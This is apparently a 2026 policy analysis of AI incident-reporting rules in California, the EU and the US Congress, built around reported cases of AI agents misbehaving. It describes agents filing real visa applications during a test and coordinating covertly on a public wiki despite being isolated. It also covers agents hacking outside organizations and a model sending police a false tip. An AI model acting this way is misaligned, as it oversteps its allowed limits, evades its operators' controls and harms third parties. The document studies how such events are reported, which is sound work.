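The White House took up the subject in October, after Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one case, in which a model in a test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself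 reported the episode to the government.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require that report. The applications injured nobody, and sending a form to the State Department does not deceive Anthropic or disable its monitoring. OpenAI's proposed amendment would probably not have covered the applications because the model seems to have used a public form as any applicant would, without bypassing security or obtaining confidential information. Yet the model had submitted applications to a real government process during a test, and a more complete set might have caused trouble for officials.

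The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, a few days later, it assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to set up a channel for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Hoefer. Congress had not passed a general reporting statute to support the demand for disclosure. As of November 30, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

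### The federal definition of a control incident

The day after the task force met, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Their guidance is the closest thing in American policy to a behavior-based trigger. It defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and that undermines its operator's safeguards. These can be policies, technical controls or security measures, and their purpose must be to keep the agent within its task or under human oversight. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.

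Hoefer explains that under this definition the AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both kinds of incident, as the attack on Hugging Face was. An event is not a control incident if an outsider's hidden instructions are the primary cause of the agent's actions.

The message board would probably qualify as a control incident, because OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and they communicated anyway. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like one too. It is debatable whether twenty unfinished forms are "significant", and whether an instruction to use a practice copy is a control or just part of the task. The definition includes policies that limit the task, so the instruction may well count as a control.

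The guidance also defines a control near miss, an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share information about both kinds of event with the three agencies. The guidance recommends that they preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. This is far more than the four items in a California report. However, the practices are voluntary and address only training and evaluation, so they don't cover a bookkeeping agent that a customer is already using.

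SB 53 could make federal guidance of this kind binding. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, and it violates state law if it fails to meet that standard. The new practices might not meet the requirement for designation. Even if they did, a developer that preferred California's narrower definition could keep using it.

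Voluntary reporting also depends on companies being willing to write down their mistakes. Hoefer warns that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's attorney general already sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attacks.

Even a binding duty to report immediately would not speed up detection if it began only on discovery. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months in detection and reporting, most of which passed before anyone at Anthropic knew of the incident.

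## What European law requires developers to report

The EU AI Act requires two groups of developers to report a "serious incident". Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are normally models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Article 73 covers developers of high-risk AI systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as credit scoring or medical diagnosis. They report to the authority that polices products in the country where the incident occurred. A business that uses a high-risk system must tell the system's developer about any serious incident.

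Matching bills is not a high-risk use, so the invoice agent would probably fall outside Article 73 even if its model were large enough for Article 55 to apply.

### How the Omnibus changed the dates

Developers have had to comply with Article 55 since August 2025. But the Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026 (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Article 73 was due to take effect the same day.

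The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. It postpones the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponed sections include the rule that determines which systems are high-risk. Article 73 is in a different chapter and its starting date seems unchanged, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it cannot take effect before that rule does. Until then, Article 55 is in practice the only one of the two duties that a company can breach.

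A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start faces no additional obligations as long as its design stays the same.

The Omnibus also changes who receives some of the reports. A company that develops both a model and a high-risk system built on that model will generally report to the AI Office, which must promptly inform the national authority. This would apply, for example, to a laboratory that trains a model and sells an agent built on it for screening job applicants.

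### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) quotes, an AI system's failure is a serious incident if it causes one of the following, even indirectly:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a serious disruption of critical infrastructure that cannot be undone;
- a breach of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights;
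- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four are outcomes, so an agent that copies itself to another machine, steals a password or turns off its monitor has not caused a serious incident until one of those outcomes follows.

The third category makes the European definition broader than California's, because someone can infringe a person's rights without injuring anyone. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, includes the example of a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks a person as unreliable, so that a lender refuses the loan. The system causes this harm indirectly, but the refusal must have happened, so an error that the lender caught in time would not count.

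The draft sets high thresholds for the other categories. Property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. Signs of serious infrastructure disruption include the need to rebuild physical structures and the permanent loss of critical components, such as power substations. It is unclear whether a one-hour blackout that left all equipment intact would qualify.

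The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses "incident" more broadly than "serious incident", for an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, particularly one with actual or potential negative consequences. A near miss can therefore be an incident but not a serious one, and developers have to report only the serious ones. This fits badly with the draft's first listed aim, to create an "early warning system" for harmful patterns, because developers don't have to report anything until harm has occurred.

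### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. Its Commitment 9 turns Article 55's phrase "without undue delay" into deadlines, which the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
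- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

For deaths and infrastructure incidents, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough to require a report. The reporting deadlines for high-risk systems are similar. According to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for software developers, Article 73 generally allows 15 days, but only 10 for a death and 2 for the most serious categories, and it requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely.

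The five-day category matters most for agents, because a breach can qualify even if nobody is hurt. A model copying its own weights to an outside server would naturally count as exfiltration, so this category is the closest thing in the European rules to a trigger for self-replication. The rule still depends on effects, so if a firewall blocked an agent's attempt to send out its weights, there would be no breach to report.

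The first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence, the company's response and any recommendations for the authorities. The company can leave gaps if it records that the information is missing. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. By then it must also provide a root cause analysis and any patterns from its monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. California, by contrast, accepts a short statement.

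These reports cover near misses only as background to a serious incident. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May would have belonged in a full report on the Hugging Face intrusion, because it was an earlier stage of the same behavior. No report would have covered it in May, because no related serious incident had happened yet.

Only the Act is binding law. The Code is voluntary. The Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity. A company that signed the Code and reported a breach on day nine would have broken its commitment, but to fine it, the Commission would have to show that nine days was an undue delay under Article 55. The Commission's guidelines state that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that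 these guidelines are not binding. The Commission's reporting template does not widen the duty to report.

### Which incidents OpenAI reported

The Hugging Face intrusion was the first prominent test of Article 55. Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them before their incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. OpenAI went public the day after it linked the break-in to its agents, so it must have told the Commission within about a day. It also submitted a formal incident report, though in September the Commission declined to say when the report had arrived.

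OpenAI did not report two other incidents. In one, between May 11 and July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a message board. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that four security researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The agents stored results there and left hints for later agents, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site. When journalists asked about the wiki incident, a Commission spokesperson confirmed having a report from OpenAI. That was probably the Hugging Face report, because Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

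The other incident involved RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the vulnerability claim. The Commission told Euractiv it had received no formal report.

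Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly, since it reported only the most serious of the three incidents. That reading is defensible under Article 3(49), because none of the published facts about the wiki or RubyGems clearly amounts to one of the four outcomes listed there. It also means the Commission learned from outsiders about behavior that began two months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

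### The investigation

On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had called a meeting of the Commission's scientific panel on October 9. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the AI Office acted on the panel's advice and asked both companies about security, external evaluations and how they monitor their models' use.

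Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, which relays the Euronews report, states that the Commission considered the information volunteered by both companies insufficient. The complaint therefore seems to have been about how much the companies disclosed, rather than whether OpenAI reported too late.

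"Investigation" may also overstate what had happened. Hardwareluxx notes that the Commission had only requested information and had not found a breach. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office had already sent requests on much the same subjects to developers of some of the most advanced models on August 29. It is therefore hard to tell how much the October step added. On November 30, Fischer and Presta still mentioned no finding or penalty when they described the investigation.

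### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

One argument against a duty to report is that the intrusion may not meet the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). Fischer and Presta observe that it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe a fundamental right or seriously harm property. Under the draft guidance on Article 73, harm to property depends on whether the owner can still use it, which also suggests that the intrusion does not qualify on that ground. If the agents had taken personal data, the intrusion might have counted as infringing a fundamental right, because the EU's Charter protects such data.

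OpenAI could also argue that the Act does not cover tests. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation built around concepts such as "placing on the market" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say that current rules do not apply to the testing phase.

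The Commission disagrees, but its officials have described its position differently. It told Soares that developers' obligations apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. A spokesperson quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* said the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The official quoted by Punto Informatico was more cautious. He said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face. Since Hugging Face is an American company, a court would want to know what the effect on the EU market was.

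The testing defense is weakened because some of the attacking agents ran on a commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI could not claim that every model involved was still in development. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act, though they warn that future incidents may not be.

OpenAI's commitment under the Code is easier to establish than its duty under the Act. The intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense, so a company that had signed Commitment 9 should have reported it. The legal duty depends on whether a court would accept the Commission's broad reading of "serious incident", and the wording of the list in Article 3(49) favors the view that OpenAI had no such duty. OpenAI's decision to report doesn't settle the question, because a company can report an incident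 without conceding that it had to.

### What the Commission can do

Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information about a general-purpose model. If this information is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also interview staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Since August, the AI Office has been able to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, or to restrict its availability in the EU.

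Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Commission can ask for information by a simple request or by a formal decision. Under the Omnibus rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. After a formal decision, the Commission can also fine the company for an incomplete answer. Hardwareluxx notes that it is not public whether the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic were simple requests or formal decisions.

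The Omnibus gives the AI Office further powers over AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which will include many agents sold by the large laboratories. The Office can order the company to explain the system, give access to it and preserve data. It can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that does not comply. Its inspectors may enter business premises only inside the EU, which excludes the California headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic.

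These powers may be hard to use. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and that the AI Office has around 125 staff. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can respond to a restriction by saying it has shut the model down and now uses another. He suggests that regulators specify the safeguards they might require, such as cutting off internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

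### Incidents with more than one agent

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) argues that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes one system, one event and a simple link between cause and harm. This criticism applies to agents in particular. The paper cites pricing algorithms at German fuel stations, which reacted to one another until prices rose without any agreement between the sellers. It also cites a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which the attackers split their operation into tasks that each looked innocent to the model.

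The problem would arise from the draft's test for direct causation, which is whether the harm would have occurred "but for" the AI system. Suppose agents from three companies send bursts of requests to a hospital's booking server, and any two bursts are enough to crash it. Removing one agent would not have prevented the crash, so none of the three counts as a direct cause. The draft also recognizes indirect causes, but its examples involve a person or business acting on one system's wrong output. The Hugging Face case is simpler in this respect, because all the attacking agents belonged to OpenAI.

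Better guidance would solve only part of this. Higher fuel prices do not obviously fit any of the four outcomes in Article 3(49), so lawmakers would have to change the definition to make that case reportable. Commission guidance can influence how authorities read the Act, but it does not have the force of law, although Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to become legally binding in August 2026. The Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules that the guidelines explain.

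The European Commission collected comments on the draft until November 7, 2025, and planned to finalize it afterwards. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* offers only the draft for download, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final text or replied publicly to this criticism. The delay to December 2027 gives it time to revise the draft but also makes finishing it less urgent.

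Fernández Ashman and colleagues also objected that the draft gave outsiders and whistleblowers no clear way to report. The AI Office has since opened several channels, including an anonymous one for people who work with AI developers. But its general complaints tool does not cover the obligations of general-purpose model developers under Articles 53 to 55, so the operator of a site like DseWiki cannot use it to complain that a developer failed to report an incident under Article 55. A separate channel accepts complaints about those articles, but only from companies that build their own products on the developer's model.

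## Proposals to require reports before harm occurs

In California and the EU, a developer usually has to report an incident only after someone has suffered harm. Several proposals from 2026 would require reports earlier. They differ on which acts must be reported and how soon, and all depend on developers noticing their own agents' misconduct and admitting it.

### The Arcadia Impact framework

The most systematic proposal comes from Gomez and colleagues, most of whom work in a taskforce at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact, with one at The Future Society, a policy organization. Their framework, which takes account of regulation up to April 2026, is a flowchart for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They began with 27 candidate criteria and kept eight:

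1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exemption, such as one for military uses, put it out of scope?
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leave the developer's systems, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, reviewers assess them as one.
5. Did harm of a recognized kind occur, and did it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
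6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. If harm was narrowly avoided, did the event reveal a failure that affects other systems or countries?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means that countries should coordinate, "alert", which means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard", which means that no international response is needed. An incident escalates at once if the answer to the third question is yes, even if no one has been hurt. Any other incident escalates only if it reaches Level 4 and spreads across borders. A revealing near miss, or a less severe incident that matters abroad, leads to an alert.

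The framework would discard the incident involving the invoice agent's $90 server, because the harm was slight and confined to one firm. If the same fault appeared in agents sold in several countries, the eighth question might raise it to an alert. A national regulator could still want a report about an incident that the framework discards.

Gomez and colleagues considered asking about intent but left it out, because reviewers can rarely determine it when they first assess an incident.

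### The test on ten incidents

They then ran ten incidents through the flowchart, varying details such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation (question 3) |
| Grok users generate nonconsensual sexualized images | Escalate | Many small harms assessed together |
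| Chatbot users show signs of psychological harm | Escalate | Many small harms assessed together |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written propaganda | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Propaganda sites contaminate chatbots' training data | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| Moltbook, an agent platform, leaves its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
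| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer | Alert | Not stated |
| Police stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| A military uses AI to select targets | Discard | Out of scope |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a violent user | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

Two of the five escalations are less certain than the table suggests. Reviewers used the framework to escalate the Grok images and the psychological harm by combining many small harms. But Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached Level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored Level 3 in several, and the framework has no way to add scores across categories. The reviewers apparently judged for themselves that the total harm was severe, and another team might have decided differently.

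The ricin case shows that the first question can exclude a case before anyone has investigated it, even though it may take an investigation to find out whether AI contributed to the plot. The framework lets reviewers record how confident they are about the cause, but this helps only if low-confidence cases can still proceed.

Of the ten cases, the coding agent is the closest to the incidents at OpenAI. After a maintainer of an open-source project rejected its proposed change, the agent researched the maintainer and publicly targeted them. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on. Gomez and colleagues list the case under loss of control but don't explain why it led only to an alert. Under their rules, the reason may be that the case involved no weapon or stolen weights, and reviewers couldn't establish that a developer had lost control without knowing who the developer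 was. An operator might even have told the agent to target the maintainer. The harm to one person was presumably below Level 4, so the case could qualify only for an alert.

An agent that nobody can trace is harder to stop, but the lack of a known developer makes escalation less likely. This seems backwards. A better rule would treat failure to identify the developer as a reason to investigate sooner.

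### The "always notify" diseases

The third question follows a rule in the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. A country that finds smallpox, SARS or a new influenza strain passing between people must notify the organization, however few cases it has. Waiting for deaths could let the disease spread too far to contain.

Gomez and colleagues argue that an AI event deserves the same treatment when it meets three conditions together:

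- there is little time to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts;
- no single party can see both the path to harm and the harm itself.

Stolen weights meet all three conditions fairly well. The developer may see the weights leave its servers, but it can't see what the thief does with them. The Hugging Face intrusion fits less clearly. Time was short, since the agents gained administrator access within a day. The third condition also holds, because OpenAI had the agents' reasoning while Hugging Face had the evidence of damage. But the agents were trying to do well on a test, and it is hard to argue that severe, irreversible harm was likely. The intrusion would probably be escalated anyway as a loss of developer control, so the list is somewhat broader than the conditions meant to justify it.

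The comparison with disease is imperfect. A laboratory test can confirm smallpox, but engineers may disagree about whether a developer has lost control of an AI system. A developer would also be reporting its own failure to an authority that might punish it, whereas a health ministry usually did not cause the outbreak it reports.

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might have decided some cases differently. They recommend exercises with a wider group. The team that built the framework also applied it. Because the incidents were already public, the test cannot show whether an authority would have received the necessary facts in time. Gomez and colleagues' main argument for mandatory reporting is that developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them.

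### Wider lists or more informative reports

After the summer's incidents, the research organization GovAI turned to what the law should require. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 18, 2026, notes that the public had learned of the incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, victims and the companies themselves, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It makes seven recommendations:

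1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbors, which limit the legal risk of reporting, to encourage early and candid reports.
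7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Under the first two recommendations, the rules would have covered OpenAI's message board in May if officials had accepted it as a near miss. The other recommendations concern what happens after a report is made.

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, would require reports of the information most likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risks. This includes unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a report could be required without either.

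How much a report should change officials' beliefs depends on what they already believe. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that a model's agents can jointly escape from a test environment. They then learn of an event that is nine times as likely if the agents have this ability as if they don't. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 9 by nine gives even odds, or 50 percent. A second, independent event of the same kind raises the chance to 90 percent, and a third to almost 99. A fourth would barely change their estimate. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to revise the list, since some events become less important to report once people understand them.

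The two proposals would cover different events. Suppose a model in a routine test finds software flaws far faster than anyone predicted, without leaving the test or breaking a rule. This isn't a near miss, because nothing has gone wrong, but Arnold and Llerena would want it reported. If a familiar kind of escape nearly causes serious harm for the tenth time, GovAI's rule would still require a report, while Arnold and Llerena's might eventually stop requiring one.

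Their standard is hard to enforce by itself. A developer could say that it expected the behavior, since models had often cheated on tests before, and that a report would therefore change nobody's mind. A regulator would have to turn the standard into a list of events that developers could check against their logs. The regulator could change this list without waiting for the legislature, which is an advantage over a fixed statute.

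The proposals also differ on how much speed matters. GovAI emphasizes early reports, while Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid deadlines for a few severe incidents. They think companies could have more time to report many others, including incidents like the Hugging Face breach. They would accept a short notice first if a full report would distract staff from containing an incident. They also favor periodic reports, which would relieve the pressure on companies to rush an assessment before a release. But a report covering April to June and due at the end of July would have described the message board nearly three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began.

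Australia's experience supports requiring a brief initial notice. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologized and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation. A rule would need to specify an address as well as a deadline, because even an email sent promptly is of little use if it sits in an inbox meant for routine questions. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

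GovAI proposes that independent investigators examine serious cases and that someone check that the developer has fixed the problem. Arnold and Llerena would require light reports for many events and fuller disclosure for a narrower set, and would let officials use investigative powers when they need more information. They worry that reports will go to an agency with no power to act on them, and they want state agencies to share what they learn with the federal government and, under confidentiality agreements, with allies.

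### The early-warning bill

In September 2026, CNA described a federal bill without naming it or its sponsor, who had called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It is almost certainly the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. CNA wrote that the bill would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight, which is the first item on Moran's list, and PYMNTS reports that Moran described his bill as an early-warning mechanism. PolicyRisk's page on the bill lists it as H.R. 9477.

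The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models the law covers, using capability or other thresholds. Developers of those models would have seven days to report after they know, or reasonably believe, that something on the list has happened:

- behavior expressing that a model is attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or obtain unauthorized access;
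- theft of model weights, certain attempts at it, or a model's own attempt to move its weights;
- capabilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks or the development of weapons of mass destruction;
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI research in ways that could threaten national security or public safety;
- a near miss involving any of these.

The first item makes the bill a pre-harm trigger because a failed attempt is enough to require a report. If the bill had been in force and had covered the models involved, it could have required a report by June 2, based on the message board that OpenAI staff noticed around May 26. It would have required one by July 4, a week before the break-in, based on the responders' findings of June 27. Both dates assume that someone recognized what the staff had seen as an attempt to get around safeguards, which OpenAI's leaders did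 not.

The near-miss clause applies only if an event was reasonably likely and posed a serious risk to the public or national security, and something other than the developer's own safeguards stopped it. Under this clause, a developer has to report that a network fault interrupted an agent just before it shut down a power grid, but not that the developer's filter stopped a user from obtaining weapon instructions. This spares companies from reporting every time their safeguards work, but officials would not learn how often only the last safeguard prevented harm.

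Moran's bill also has a narrower exemption for tests than California's law. A developer may leave behavior out of its reports only if a test designed to provoke it was the sole cause, the model was not in production use at the time, and the behavior does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. The last condition will cause arguments, since people usually run such tests to find out what a model would do in deployment.

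### Other bills in Congress

The Frontier Act would set a faster deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The analysis also reports that three of the bill's four definitions of such an incident do not require harm. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July with four cosponsors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with the Democrat Ted Lieu, would also require companies to report incidents or faults to the government, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026).

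The Senate measure enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would instead require companies to disclose information about their models and safeguards. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that its sponsors, Democrats Chris Coons and Brian Schatz and Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford, introduced it on September 24. WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. Companies would have to disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and how they prevent misuse and dangerous operation, and update these disclosures when they release a model or change one substantially. These disclosures can't replace incident reports, because a developer could describe all its safeguards accurately without mentioning that an agent had evaded one of them the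 previous week.

A fourth approach is voluntary reporting. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for collecting reports of AI vulnerabilities and failures in a national database. The program could help officials agree on definitions, but a company that wanted to keep quiet could choose not to take part.

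In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force was also considering mandatory reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force had 120 days from October 4, until February 1, 2027, to make recommendations.

Some advocates doubt that reports will achieve much by themselves. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organizations in arguing that transparency would fall short without binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Without such standards, officials could learn from a report that a developer's controls had failed, but the developer would not have been required to have better ones.

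### Why looking harder looks worse

Suppose two developers each have 20 reportable events in a year. One catches 90 percent of them and files 18 reports, and the other catches 20 percent and files 4. The first files more reports because it monitors its agents better, but anyone who judges safety by the number of reports will conclude that the second is more than four times as safe. The first developer's reports also give journalists, plaintiffs and regulators more material.

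In the October visa case, Anthropic told the authorities about several incidents it had detected in late September, some of them months old. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the White House responded that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate remedies, though it did not specify any penalties. That response was reasonable, given that Anthropic's model had sent police a false murder report, but a company that had never detected such incidents would have had nothing to report and would have avoided the rebuke. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said in an interview that companies are responsible if their products hack websites, and also asked them for "candid and comprehensive" dialogue. A company's lawyers may well advise it that these two demands conflict.

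The incentive can be written as a simple inequality. Let R be the cost to a company of reporting an event, H the cost if it conceals the event and the event comes to light, and q the chance that this happens. A company that considers only money will report when

R < q × H

If a report costs a company $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and exposure after concealment costs $20 million, the company reports only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. A safe harbor lowers the cost of reporting, penalties for concealment raise the cost of exposure, and whistleblowers, victims and outside evaluators raise the chance of exposure. None of these helps with an event the company never noticed, so a reporting rule also needs a minimum duty to monitor for such events.

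### Safe harbors

Moran's bill would lower R without granting immunity. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The same protection would cover materials the developer created solely to prepare the report, but presumably not ordinary logs. A victim could still sue using evidence obtained independently, such as Hugging Face's own log of the attack.

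The bill would also increase the penalty for failing to report. Commerce could impose up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offense. A report thirty days late could cost as much as $60 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The bill's ban on using a developer's report to regulate that developer is a problem for any system of escalating oversight. An agency that learns from a report that an AI agent resists shutdown should be able to restrict the agent. The bill makes an exception for preventing risks to national security or public safety, which would probably cover an emergency restriction. The developer could more easily challenge a routine requirement, such as six months of closer monitoring.

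*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the policy institute IAPS, combines liability protection with a financial incentive. In one version, developers would pay a sum before joining a voluntary framework and recover it gradually as they took part in good faith. The payment would give companies a reason to keep filing reports in years when little happens, though someone would have to decide whether a year without reports was uneventful or problems went unnoticed. GovAI's suggestion to pilot safe harbors seems sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection AI companies need to report candidly.

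### The aviation model

Aviation is the most familiar example of confidential safety reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studied nine industries and found that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight separate voluntary programs, for groups such as pilots, technicians, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. People in different jobs see different parts of an event, and evidence of an agent incident is similarly split among the developer, the operator, the cloud provider and the victim.

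Voluntary reports can be surprisingly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the aviation administration's reporting systems capture 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff contributed 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent. This is encouraging but weak evidence about reporting of AI incidents, because a pilot who reports a wildlife collision is not admitting to a mistake, and the damage is often visible on the aircraft.

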